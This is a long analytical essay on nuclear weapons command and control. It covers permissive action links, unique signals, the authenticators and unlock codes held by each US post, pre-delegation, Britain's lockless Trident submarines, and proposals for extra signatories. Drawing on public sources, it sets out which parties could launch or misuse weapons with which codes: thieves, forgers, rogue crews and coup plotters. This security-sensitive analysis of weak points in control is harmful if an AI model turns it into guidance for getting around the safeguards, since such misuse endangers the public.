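Some signals inside a nuclear weapon look like unlock codes, but their purpose is to prevent an accident, such as a crash, a fire or a stray current, from arming the weapon. They do not need to be secret.

In the same February 1961 conversation, Stern described a serviceman at a depot in Seneca, New York, who had screwed together two parts of a warhead, closing all its circuits. The warhead would have exploded at once if it had contained a component whose name the censors also removed. The man was not trying to detonate anything, so secrecy would not have helped.

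Modern US weapons keep their detonators behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy except through heavy-duty switches called strong links. One of these switches closes only when it receives a "unique signal", a fixed pattern of events that indicates an operator intends to use the weapon. A typical pattern has 24 events, each of one of two kinds, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible patterns, compared with a million for a six-digit unlock code. Yet the designers usually left the unique signal unclassified and used the same one in every switch of a given model. They chose an irregular pattern because a damaged circuit might produce a steady or repeating pulse but is very unlikely to produce that pattern by chance.

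Anybody who looks up the pattern can reproduce it, which is acceptable because the PAL is there to stop unauthorised people. A secret code keeps out people who don't know it, but it does not stop a short circuit from bridging a switch.

Safety engineers can set a numerical target because an accident involves no opponent who plans. According to Stevens, one of the main US limits is a one-in-a-million chance that an accident will produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. He doubts that anyone can set such a target for use control, because the risk depends on who the opponent is and what he can do. The guessing odds above are exact, but they apply only to an opponent who tries to guess the code.

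Since the early 1960s, Sandia has used separate hardware and separate design teams for safety devices and PALs. Both are open switches in the arming circuit, but they should close at different times. The crew needs the PAL switch to close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

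Use control and safety came into conflict in a version of the B61 bomb on alert in Europe. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he believed was the latest practicable time. The Air Force preferred to take the safety switch out of use when crews loaded the bomb. The aircraft then stood on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two main protections against accidental detonation, although the PAL was unaffected. This case fits the Pentagon manual's statement that use control and safety are "inseparable", since engineers can build the devices separately but have to judge their effects together.

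### Resistance to tampering

In 1962 Wiesner said that a lock is of little use if a thief can bypass it, and he recommended research into weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried. Kennedy ordered urgent work on more advanced devices. Livermore began the research, and in 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the weapons, moved it to Sandia. Stevens writes that the technology was ready by 1965 but had no customer. According to Stein and Feaver, it later went into weapons with category D and F locks.

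No public test settles how well these locks work, so the evidence is reported belief. Stein and Feaver wrote in 1987 that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was thought unable to cause a detonation without the code. The Department of Defense claimed less in 1996, writing that use control measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The two statements may both be true, because the Department's wording covers weapons of every age and older locks offered less protection.

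### The weapon as the checker

A crew that doubts an order may refuse to act on it, even if the codes match. Threats, bribes and persuasion don't work on a lock, but it opens for anyone who sends the correct code.

Training codes partly address this weakness. Some locks accept these codes and give a response that is useful in an exercise, but they don't unlock the weapon. If exercise messages contain only training codes, the weapons will stay locked even if STRATCOM retransmits a practice order as real and a crew believes it. This protection depends on keeping live codes out of exercise messages.

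A lock that compares digits also has the same weakness as the crew's safe. A lock that checked a digital signature would avoid this weakness, because the weapon would hold only a public key. A Sandia training course from 1998, released with heavy deletions, mentions a prototype PAL based on public-key cryptography that the US had built but not deployed. Even such a lock would accept a signature from anyone who had the private key, whether or not they were its rightful owner.

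## Who holds each code, and why

How much a code protects depends on who has it. The table lists who holds each code for US strategic forces and draws mainly on Blair's 2018 article and his 2020 timeline.

| Holder | Identity code | Sealed authenticator | Unlock code |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Holds it in peacetime, on the card | Never | Never |
| Command centre | Holds a copy in peacetime, to check the president | Holds it in peacetime | Holds it in peacetime |
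| Alternate and airborne posts | Some reportedly hold a copy in peacetime; the rest presumably do | Hold it in peacetime | Hold it in peacetime |
| Launch crew | Never | Holds it in peacetime, under seal; the code to compare it with comes in the order | Only with an order |
| Weapon or launcher | Never | None, as far as the public record shows | Can recognise the code in peacetime; the crew enters it only after an order |

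Other people besides the president have identity codes. The vice-president has a separate football containing codes, according to Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*. When most of the leadership gathers in one place, as for a State of the Union address, one official stays away as the "designated survivor", accompanied by an aide carrying another football and card. The Federal Emergency Management Agency tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the command centre can work out who is president and therefore whose code counts.

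Alert B-1 bombers were an exception to the last column. Ground personnel unlocked the PALs in the bombers' weapons before take-off, so they presumably received some unlock codes without a launch order.

### From the threat to the custodian

Most of the table follows from one rule. People need a copy of any code they have to check, and they should not have a code meant to restrain them.

A launch crew keeps authenticators in its safe to compare with incoming orders, because it has to recognise a true order within a minute or two without calling anyone.

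Unlock codes guard against whoever has the weapon. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who has collected the open literature on PALs, says the designers had in mind terrorists with a stolen bomb, insane American officers, and allies who might use the weapons they host for their own purposes. A launch crew belongs on that list too, however loyal it is, because it has access to its missiles every day. If the crew kept the unlock code in the safe with the authenticator, the lock would still stop a thief who got the weapon without the contents of the safe, but it would no longer restrain the crew.

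Senior officers were also a concern. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, a Cold War head of the Strategic Air Command (STRATCOM's predecessor), and used to fear that Power was unstable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair said that concern about the military acting without civilian authority dated from the Truman years, and that Cold War thinking assumed that top leaders would be sane.

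That assumption explains the president's row. No code exists to restrain him, so he needs only the one that identifies him. The other two codes would be of little use to him because the command centre composes and transmits the order. Keeping them off his card also means that a lost card reveals no code that a crew or a weapon would accept.

The rule does not hold at the command centre. Its officers need the identity code to check the president, the authenticator because the crews will look for it, and the unlock code because the crews don't have it. Because their job requires all three, no code can restrain them. The two-person rule, guards, procedures and the selection of reliable people have to restrain them instead.

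### Permission and ability

According to Bellovin, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes the authorising message from the enabling message in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. The authorising message comes from the national leadership and gives permission to use nuclear weapons. The enabling message is the unlock code, which makes the weapons usable.

Permission to use a nuclear weapon depends on who gives it, so a forged authorising message confers none, even if it deceives the crew. Anyone with the right digits, however, can unlock the weapon. A president can cancel permission by saying so, but cannot make an officer forget a code. To take away the ability to unlock the weapon, the custodian has to collect every copy of the code or change the lock.

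In the United States, one command post sends both the authentication code and the unlock code in the same launch order. Feaver distinguishes the codes by what they do, which doesn't settle whether different people should send them.

A launch order also gives the crew the unlock code. In their War on the Rocks article, Blair, Philippe and Weiner warn that after a first limited strike, nobody resets the launch codes and the crews do not return their keys to the safes, so the system stays ready for more strikes. The rule that crews should not have unlock codes therefore gives full protection only until the first real order arrives.

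### Command posts that hold both codes

An unpublished Pentagon instruction makes the president "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons", according to a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) that quotes the Pentagon's handbook. By Blair's account, the president holds neither the codes that authenticate orders nor the codes that unlock weapons, while several military posts hold both.

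Blair wrote in 2018 that high-level command centres "exclusively" hold the authorisation and unlock codes, and in 2020 that pre-delegation had left the codes "dispersed throughout the military". Both statements can be true if "exclusively" means that neither the president nor the crews hold the codes, and "dispersed" refers to the number of posts that do.

According to Blair, the formal first backup to the Pentagon is an alternate centre near Fort Ritchie in Maryland, provided that it is fully running. The second is the E-4, a militarised Boeing 747 that waits on alert near Washington or follows the president on trips. Blair wrote in 2018 that the E-4 carries every code needed to issue a launch order and trails a five-mile antenna to reach submarines. In practice, he expected STRATCOM's headquarters near Omaha to take over, because it is always on high alert and better equipped. Gronlund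 and colleagues also name STRATCOM as the backup.

Bellovin writes that PAL codes are "fairly widely disseminated", though not down to the commanders of individual weapons, and that authorisation codes are much more tightly held. In Blair's account, by contrast, the same posts hold both kinds of code.

Bellovin and Blair disagree much less if they are writing about different locks. Bellovin writes about the PAL, which staff at many sites have to open, relock and rekey. He reports that at least some Air Force bases regularly have PAL codes on hand, apparently in encrypted form, and that the codes are among the first things to destroy in an emergency. If the decryption key is held elsewhere, a base could keep the codes for years without being able to use them, and wide distribution would be much less dangerous than it sounds. Blair was writing about the codes that a launch order carries to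 the strategic forces. Most of those codes seem to act on the launch system instead of the warhead.

"Authorisation code" is ambiguous as well. Every Minuteman launch centre keeps sealed authenticators in a safe, so there are many copies of those. Bellovin probably means readable copies, or the authority to issue an order.

Bellovin and Blair agree that a crew has no unlock code before an order. Bellovin's wording implies that some posts above the crews have unlock codes without authorisation codes, but Blair mentions no such post. Blair is the better source on the strategic forces because he handled authenticators himself and later served as a support officer for an airborne command post. Bellovin cites no source for this point and claims no expertise in weapons design. For PALs on stored weapons, Bellovin's claim is plausible, and Blair wrote nothing against it.

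### Few custodians or many

Donald Cotter of Sandia explained in 1987 that an enemy could destroy every copy of the codes if too few places held them. But he also warned, in a passage Bellovin quotes, that "Distributing codes too widely could compromise control." Cotter wrote that the planners gave high priority to surviving an attack. Their scheme let commanders distribute codes flexibly in a crisis and take back control afterwards.

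An invented example shows how the two risks change. Suppose that each fixed command post has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an attack, that each airborne post has a one-in-two chance, and that someone misuses the codes at each post once in 10,000 years on average. What happens at one post does not affect the others.

| Posts with the codes | Chance that an attack destroys them all | Chance of misuse somewhere in a year |
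|---|---|---|
| 1 fixed post | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 fixed posts | 59% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 fixed posts | 12% | 1 in 500 |
| 3 airborne posts | 12.5% | About 1 in 3,300 |

The risk of misuse grows almost in proportion to the number of posts, while each added post reduces the risk of losing every copy by less than the one before. Three posts that are hard to hit protect against that loss about as well as twenty that are easy to hit, with less than a sixth of the risk of misuse. The real odds are secret, and this comparison assumes that each post's survival is independent of the others', which would not hold if an enemy targeted them all together.

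During the Cold War, the Strategic Air Command kept an airborne command post in flight at all times. Blair, who worked in support of these aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, thought they alone had a decent chance of surviving a Soviet first strike, but he doubted they would function well afterward. The plane's long antenna tended to jam as it unspooled, and studies predicted that electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Blair wrote in 2020 that engineers had since protected the electronics of command aircraft, but that the president's airborne post was still kept on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy it.

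Presidents also dispersed the authority to order a strike, because surviving codes are useless if nobody alive is authorized to use them. Pre-delegation let commanders order nuclear strikes without the president if either communications had failed or the top leaders were incapacitated, and an identified enemy had carried out confirmed nuclear attacks on US or allied territory or forces. Senior commanders passed this authority down to admirals and generals, generally of two-star rank, and to the senior officer aboard Looking Glass. Once the conditions were met, these officers had almost complete discretion. One of Blair's former superiors, who became deputy commander of the Strategic Air Command under Reagan, told Blair after retiring that he himself could have ordered an all-out attack.

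Officers who had the authority to launch could not use it without the codes, so they had to be given the codes too. Blair says that President Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly withdrew the authority in about 1993 but did not collect the codes, so the officers could still launch without permission.

Leaving the codes where they were may have made sense because a president could delegate authority by voice to a general who already had them, but would have no time in an emergency to deliver them to one who did not. Blair expected that a president who chose to ride out an attack would almost certainly face the question of delegation during the emergency.

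The withdrawal is better supported than the claim that the codes stayed out. Blair learned of the withdrawal from senior generals who had held top nuclear posts, and Perry confirmed it, but Blair names no witness for the claim about the codes. Even so, the question of authority is not entirely settled, since Singh (2018) wrote in *Unchecked and Unbalanced* that the extent of pre-delegation was still unclear.

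### France and other nuclear states

A survey on the defence website War on the Rocks found no single national model for dividing control of nuclear weapons, although almost every nuclear state claims some form of two-person rule. Unlike the United States, many give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff. Singh classes the United States, Britain, France and North Korea as highly centralised, China, Israel, India and Pakistan as more collective, and Russia as somewhere between.

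The Soviet Union seems to have relied more on surveillance of its personnel than on locks on its weapons. The United States offered it details of PALs as early as 1971, but it was not interested. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets had no PALs and instead used people to watch people who watched other people. Bellovin, who reports this, adds that a former Soviet general implied there had been some technical controls at some point.

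The Ministère de la Défense's *Décret n° 2007-1107* (2007) places France's inspector of nuclear weapons, a general officer, directly under the president, so he does not answer to the commanders whose arrangements he examines. The inspector verifies the measures that secure "contrôle gouvernemental", or government control, of the deterrent. The decree divides this control into three aspects. The first, control of engagement, is meant to guarantee that the president can commit the forces.

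The decree is evidence of separate oversight, but not that the inspector holds any codes. An essay in IRSEM's *articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucleaire* (2025), a collection from the French military's strategic research institute, states that only the head of state can transmit the "codes d'engagement". If that phrase means codes that the forces or their weapons accept, the French president has more than an American president's card provides. It could equally mean a code that identifies him. The essay also takes the 1994 defence white paper as its reference, so it may describe an older arrangement. France is a good example of a government checking its forces through its own channel, but a poor basis for claims about who holds which code.

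### Two more officials to confirm an order

During the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs that any emergency order from President Nixon should go through him or Kissinger first. Gronlund and colleagues point out that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene and that it is unclear what would have happened if Nixon had ordered an attack.

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Betts, a political scientist, and Waxman, a law professor, proposed a formal check on a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first. The command centre would authenticate the president as it does now, but the defence secretary would also certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint someone to act in their place. Betts and Waxman expanded the idea in *The President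 and the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 2018).

The secretary currently certifies nothing. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the military chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the senior commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. Blair thinks this exception explains why the launch procedure can skip the secretary.

The secretary's certificate would repeat, more reliably, the identity check that a duty officer now makes by comparing two letters. Someone who knows the president can ask him what is going on and notice if he sounds drunk, and an intruder with a stolen card would have to fool a second person. The attorney general would judge whether the order is legal, which no code can do.

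Betts and Waxman argue that their scheme would also protect a president whose order is sound, because officers who doubt the order might otherwise refuse it. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that if a lawyer had advised him an order was illegal, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know.

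Critics object most often to the delay. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that extra steps would weaken deterrence by making adversaries doubt that US weapons will work when needed. Her strongest examples concern a vote by the 535 members of Congress. She concedes that two cabinet officers would take less time, but she still thinks the delay is unwise and would rather have them consult Congress in peacetime.

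Betts and Waxman reply that their rule would not apply once an enemy nuclear attack was under way, which answers most of the objection. It does not cover the case in which an enemy seems about to launch and the president wants to strike first. For that case they recommend relying on conventional weapons, though they admit that these might miss part of the enemy's arsenal.

They list false warnings from faulty sensors among the dangers that extra signatures would reduce, but do not acknowledge that the exemption for retaliation leaves this danger in place. A president who believes a false warning thinks he is retaliating, so he would use the exempt procedure. Blair, who favoured extra signatures for first use, could not see how they would help when a president has only minutes to respond to a warning.

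Reaching the officials may be harder than making the decision. Blair wrote that in exercises and real missile alerts, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. IESD's *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)* (2024) recounts that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin went into hospital in January 2024 and did not tell the Pentagon or the White House until two days later. Gronlund and colleagues suggest using the tracking system for the line of succession, which already covers both officials. Designees would fill some gaps. Finding two people should not be difficult if a president has been considering a first strike for days.

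A law that let subordinates block the president's order might take away part of his constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Singh, who supports the proposal, replies that the secretary would only authenticate the order and the attorney general would only affirm its legality, so either could sign for a strike he thought foolish. Betts and Waxman rely on Congress's powers to declare war and regulate the military, and they expect the courts to decline to settle the matter. A president could avoid the constitutional dispute by adopting the rule through an executive order, but he or a successor could also waive it.

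The president could also dismiss an official who refused to sign. Gronlund and colleagues think this defeats the scheme, because he could keep firing replacements until somebody agreed. They would instead require the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice-president and the Speaker of the House, whom he cannot fire. Their rule would also cover retaliation, but authority would revert to the president alone if the command centre could not reach the others. Singh responds by citing October 1973, when Nixon wanted to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and his attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than do it. The prosecutor was still dismissed, and the crisis crippled Nixon's presidency. Singh hopes the prospect of a similar crisis would deter a president, but also warns that presidents might fill both posts with loyalists.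 Dismissals take time and attract attention, which would hinder an impulsive president more than a patient one.

Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is some evidence about deterrence but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a president gave an irrational order, because no president is known to have given one.

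Blair wanted to go further by having the secretary judge whether a first strike served the national interest, after a group of senior legislators had voted on it. He also proposed routing the order through the secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of STRATCOM, who could stop it before it reached the crews.

The change of route matters because a certificate alone would not change who has the codes. Even if the command centre had strict instructions never to compose a first-use order without both signatures, its officers would still be able to compose one. The crews could not tell whether both officials had signed unless launch orders also carried a code that only those two could supply.

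## What one code allows without the other

How useful each code is depends on who might misuse it. The table covers four cases: a thief with one weapon, a crew on duty in a Minuteman launch centre, an outsider who can transmit messages formatted as launch orders, and an insider at a command centre. It is based on former officers' descriptions of US arrangements and on the assumption that the locks work as reported.

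| Codes in hand | Thief with a weapon | Launch crew | Outside forger | Command-centre insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Has a weapon that should not detonate | Cannot recognise a true order and cannot fire | Can send only orders that crews should reject | Can delay an order but cannot issue one that crews should accept |
| Authenticators only | Gains nothing, because the weapon does not check them | Can recognise a true order but cannot fire | Can make crews believe a false order, but their missiles stay locked | Same as the forger, with easier access to the real channels |
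| Unlock codes only | Can open the lock if the code fits that weapon, but still has to arm it | Can fire without an order if a second crew joins in | Can send a working code in an order that crews should reject | Can make missiles usable, but needs crews willing to fire without a valid order |
| Both | Gains nothing beyond the unlock code | Can fire if a second crew joins in, and is better placed to deceive that crew | Can send an order that crews believe and can carry out | Can issue a complete launch order |

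In peacetime a launch crew has authenticators only, while the command centre has both codes.

A thief needs the code for the permissive action link (PAL) in the weapon he stole, and a launch crew needs the code for its launch system, so neither could use the other's code.

Ukraine is the best-known case of a state that held nuclear weapons without the codes to unlock them. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left nuclear missiles and bombers on Ukrainian soil. William Martel wrote in 1998 that by early 1994 Ukraine lacked full control of them only because it could not bypass the Russian PALs. But Thomas Reed claimed that the Soviets had no PALs, which weakens the case as evidence that coded locks work.

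The forger's column assumes that a crew always stands between the forger and the missile. Blair saw a remote possibility that a cyberattack could launch silo missiles without the crews. He wrote that officials cannot guarantee that the launch circuits are free of bugs, and that many electronic components come from foreign suppliers without effective oversight. But Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an undated article from an Air Force public affairs office, quotes an Air Force officer who says the missile complex is "off the grid" and that nobody could hack in. Another officer calls the age of the equipment "protection through antiquity". Isolation protects against attacks over a network, but much less against Blair's other concern, parts that were already faulty or deliberately compromised when technicians installed them.

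An impostor who could pass for the president would need neither code in the table, because the command centre would add both for him. The two-letter check on the president therefore protects both codes from misuse by an impostor, such as the Russian hacker imagined in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an article archived in January 2017.

### Lost codes

Losing a code can matter as much as having it stolen. If every command post that could send an order has lost its authenticators, a genuine order from the president will reach the crews without a matching code, and they should refuse it. If the posts have lost the unlock codes instead, the crews may be sure the order is genuine but unable to carry it out.

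A missing unlock code is harder for a crew to work around than a failed authentication check. A crew that had felt the ground shake might break the rules, trust an order that failed the check and use the unlock code it contained. If the order contained no unlock code, the crew could not use its weapons.

The effect of losing a code also depends on who loses it. Five launch centres share control of a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, so if one crew cannot read its authenticator, the other four can still fire the missiles. Wiese reports that the missiles can also be set to accept launch commands by radio from an aircraft, in case all the crews in a complex are compromised. A submarine's missiles have no second crew, so if the officers on board lose their authenticators, they cannot authenticate an order and nobody else can fire the missiles.

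Britain avoids the risk of losing an unlock code by not having one.

### Britain's order without a lock

All of Britain's nuclear weapons are now on Trident missiles in four submarines, one of which is always on patrol. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes how an order would reach the submarine on patrol. John Gower commanded two submarines and was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command, but he used only information that was already public.

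Only the prime minister can order a launch, although he may name deputies to decide if he is killed. From a secure site in or near London, normally a bunker under the Ministry of Defence, the order goes through these steps:

1. Officials draft a message that names the chosen set of targets and the date and time of launch.
2. The prime minister authenticates the message, and two officers in his presence encode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. Two authorised operators then handle it at every stage.
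3. On the submarine, two officers authenticate the message and decode it with matching sets. Neither of them is the captain.
4. The crew targets the missiles and takes the boat to a launch position.

The message does not unlock the missiles. Gower writes that the system has no permissive action links (PALs), "either physical or electronic", and that each submarine evidently sails with all the information it needs to launch its missiles.

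A British crew is always able to fire without waiting for an unlock code, while a US crew reaches that position only after an order. A forger who had both sets of cryptographic material and a way to transmit would therefore not need an unlock code as well. This means that the check on the message has to be very good, and drills have to be kept well separated from real orders. Gower says British firing drills use entirely separate encryption and dummy information so that no crew can mistake a drill for the real thing. A mistake like the practice order that Blair says STRATCOM retransmitted as real would be more dangerous on a submarine without a lock.

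The British weapons have no lock because an attack could destroy the British government. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each submarine, to be read only if that has happened. A captain who suspects it has must go through a long series of checks before he opens the letter. If it tells him to retaliate, he has the dead prime minister's permission, but he could not act on it if the missiles needed a code from London. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) traces this problem to the arrival of the Polaris submarines, the predecessors of the Trident boats, in the 1960s.

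The Navy could keep an unlock code on board in the same safe as the letter. That would meet the need for a last resort, but the lock would then restrain the crew no more than the safe does.

### The bicycle-lock key

In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that, until the Royal Air Force withdrew its last nuclear bomb in 1998, people armed Britain's older air-dropped bombs by turning a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The bombs themselves had no other security, according to an account of the programme by World Socialist Web Site (2007).

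BEagle (2017), a pseudonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, disputes the impression given by *Newsnight*'s account. He says that each key fitted only one weapon and that at least two authorised people, each able to spot a wrong act by the other, had to be present when anyone opened the arming panel. His word carries limited weight because he is pseudonymous, but the two accounts are compatible, since *Newsnight* described the lock and he described the people around it. Anyone who took both the bomb and its key could have got past the lock, whatever the rules about who should be in the room.

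The programme also showed secret papers from 1966. Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had proposed fitting PALs to British weapons because the government would need to be certain they were under "ironclad" control. The government dropped the plan after the Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances.

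The World Socialist Web Site is a partisan outlet and careless about the American background. It reports that President Kennedy introduced PALs in 1960, but he took office in 1961. The most useful parts of its report are the quotations from the 1966 papers and the ministry's response.

### Can officers be trusted without a lock?

In 1966 the Navy appealed to its officers' honour. By 2007 the Ministry of Defence had a better argument. It said a Trident launch needs so many key people, from a crew of about 150, to act together that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" on a missile submarine. *Newsnight* was also told that crews learn to spot and deal with a rogue commander.

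Requiring the crew's cooperation for a launch protects well against one mad captain. It protects less well against a forged order, because a crew that accepted the order would act together in good faith. Most of a US submarine's crew also had to cooperate in a launch, yet a commission under the first President Bush still recommended a coded control.

More custodians of the codes might survive an attack on the United States than one on Britain. The United States can spread copies of its codes among distant bases and aircraft, while Britain is small and, according to Gower, vulnerable to "an overwhelming strike". The case for sailing without a lock is therefore stronger for Britain than for the United States, and it depends more on geography than on the character of naval officers.

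A dispute in the comments below Gower's article shows what relying on officers can mean in practice. Commander Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a Polaris submarine, wrote that he and his captain had agreed what to do if they were ordered to fire when nothing else suggested that Britain was under attack. Instead of firing at once, they would have checked whether the BBC was broadcasting as normal, and might have broken radio silence to call home. Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. Forsyth answered that they had been ready to fire in retaliation, which was what their briefing had prepared them for.

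Critics of the British system usually fear that officers will fire without an order, but Forsyth and his captain were prepared to hold back a launch after a properly authenticated one. Zuckerman's coded lock would not have changed that, because a lock can only prevent a launch. Their agreement does weaken the Navy's 1966 claim, because two trusted officers planned to delay a clear order in difficult circumstances.

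Forsyth and Gower also disagree about whether a captain should judge an order's legality. Forsyth argues that the captain gives his own permission when he turns his key, so once the code matches, he is responsible for making a moral choice and needs to know enough to make it. Gower says that British captains do not know what the targets are, and that this absolves them. In his view, the crew only has to check that the order is authentic.

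### The position now

British governments have been reluctant to discuss this. Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the Trident missiles would have coded locks and whether Britain alone would control them (Hansard, 1995). Lord Henley, for the government, declined to comment in detail and said that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent".

Gower's statement that there are no PALs is the firmest public evidence, because he worked on the system until 2014. UK Defence Journal, a defence news website, also reports in an undated article that the missiles need no external codes, and in another article that a submarine commander with his crew's support could launch without receiving any code from higher command. According to The Japan Times (2025), the crew of HMS Vanguard showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where they keep the launch key when he watched a launch drill in March 2025.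 A key on board fits the older accounts. It does not rule out a code as well, but nothing public suggests that Britain has added one.

British missiles have had no targets loaded since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. This makes a sudden launch less likely, but Gower describes the notice period as a political signal and says that nothing physical prevents a faster launch.

### Selective and universal unlock codes

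A US crew can come to resemble a British one during a war. Blair and colleagues argued in November 2020 that the American system protects weapons well until the president's first order but much less well afterward.

In one imagined scenario, Russia fires a few low-yield nuclear weapons during a war in Europe. The US president authorises a limited reply just before a helicopter takes him from the White House. The launch order contains a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire particular missiles at particular targets.

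If the president sends only that code, most of the force stays locked. Blair and colleagues think he would have several reasons to send more:

- A missile may fail to launch, or its warhead may fail to destroy the target, so planners will want a backup.
- A fleeting target may appear during the minutes that crews need to prepare (two to seven for silo missiles, 15 to 20 for submarines).
- The president may be about to lose contact with the military, or may die before anyone can establish who succeeds him.
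- After the first strike, planners may have to assign the remaining weapons to new targets.

He could deal with some of these by sending several selective codes, with instructions on when to use each and whether to wait for further approval. The military could then carry out the backup strikes without authenticating him again. A submarine that has fired one missile can pause and resume later without repeating its full checklist, so a further launch might take little more than turning a key.

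The other solution is a universal unlock code, which is sent to every launch crew and command post at once and unlocks every missile. It gives commanders the most flexibility if the president disappears or Russia suddenly escalates. It also lets a submarine crew that has lost contact decide on its own to fire a salvo. Once the crews have the code, only procedure and their own discipline restrain them.

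Blair and colleagues add that the universal code would let the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM order strikes the president had not authorised. But by Blair's account, those posts already have the unlock codes in peacetime, so the broadcast changes much more for the crews than for them.

### Locking the missiles again

If the fighting pauses, or the president decides against more strikes, the crews still have the codes. To restore the lock, the National Security Agency has to issue new codes, and somebody has to carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine.

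At a missile base, changing the codes often takes a full day and interrupts many routine activities. Some submarines would need days or weeks just to return to port. When a ceasefire began, submarine crews might therefore still be able to fire hundreds of warheads without permission, and an enemy would be unable to verify that they would not.

The same delay would make it harder to respond to the theft of a code. If the custodians learned of a theft, they would have to choose between keeping a code they no longer trusted and starting a change that would take weeks to reach the whole fleet. It is not publicly known whether submarines carry spare sets of codes for this purpose.

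Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can offer both tight control and the flexibility that limited nuclear war demands, so the United States should rely less on limited strikes and keep nuclear weapons only to deter threats to its existence. They do not suggest that the chain of command is full of people eager to start a nuclear war.

The paper's argument is stronger on the mechanics of relocking than on how likely a president is to release the universal code. The paper gives reasons why he might, but cites no exercise or plan in which one did. A president who feared misuse more than lost communications could send a single selective code and accept that he might be unable to order a second strike. The seriousness of the danger depends on which fear would weigh more with a president leaving by helicopter.

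### Two votes out of five

Blair and colleagues also point out that ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles, but a launch needs only two "votes". Wiese explains that each vote comes from a separate two-person crew, so a launch takes four of the ten people, not two.

The number of votes is another compromise between positive and negative control. As an invented example, suppose that the five crews act independently and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to join a wrongful launch once it has the unlock code. Each also has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to carry out a true order, because an attack has destroyed its centre or because it refuses.

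| Votes required | Chance that enough crews join a wrongful launch | Chance that too few crews carry out a true order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 3 | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 120 |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | 41% |

With these figures, requiring a second vote makes a wrongful launch about 500 times less likely and still leaves a true order very likely to succeed. Requiring a third would add much more protection but would make a true order about 19 times as likely to fail. None of the thresholds helps against a convincing forgery, because all five crews would believe the order and vote to launch.

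No one seems to have replied directly to Blair and colleagues. The closest response is a letter by Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, to the physicist Frank von Hippel. Von Hippel had written that "not a single system" dealt with a mistaken or unauthorised launch of silo missiles. In *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, Costlow (2024) replied that every launch centre and the airborne launch system can send a command that inhibits a launch. He also cited manual locks, safing pins and Air Force studies in which teams look for ways an unauthorised launch might happen.

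Blair and colleagues leave out one safeguard, the command to inhibit. If two crews went rogue after a universal code had arrived, a third might be able to stop them. But Wiese reports that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force wants this override so that a single disobedient crew cannot block the president. The equipment presumably cannot distinguish loyal crews from rogue ones, so several rogue crews might also be able to override a loyal one. Neither source gives the number of inhibit commands needed to defeat two votes.

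Costlow's letter does not discuss the period after a limited strike, when the codes have already been released. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) said that unauthorised launch had not been his subject. He was worried that the president might authorise a launch by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide. Reformers in general have also turned away from unauthorised launch, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the present debate as being about an unwise first strike instead. This shift may be why the argument about unlock codes has attracted so little attention.

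### What the plotters of a coup would need

In a coup, the people misusing the codes may be the ones whose job is to guard them. How much the separation of codes hinders them depends on what they have seized.

Like the thief, plotters who captured a storage site or a convoy could display the weapons, but the PALs should stop them from detonating any. A government without such locks has worse options. During the generals' revolt against President de Gaulle, France reportedly set off a test device in Algeria so that the rebels could not take it.

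Plotters would have to win over the crews of at least two launch centres in the same squadron, and those crews would have no unlock codes before an order arrived. If the United States had just carried out a limited strike and broadcast the universal code, the crews would already have the code they needed.

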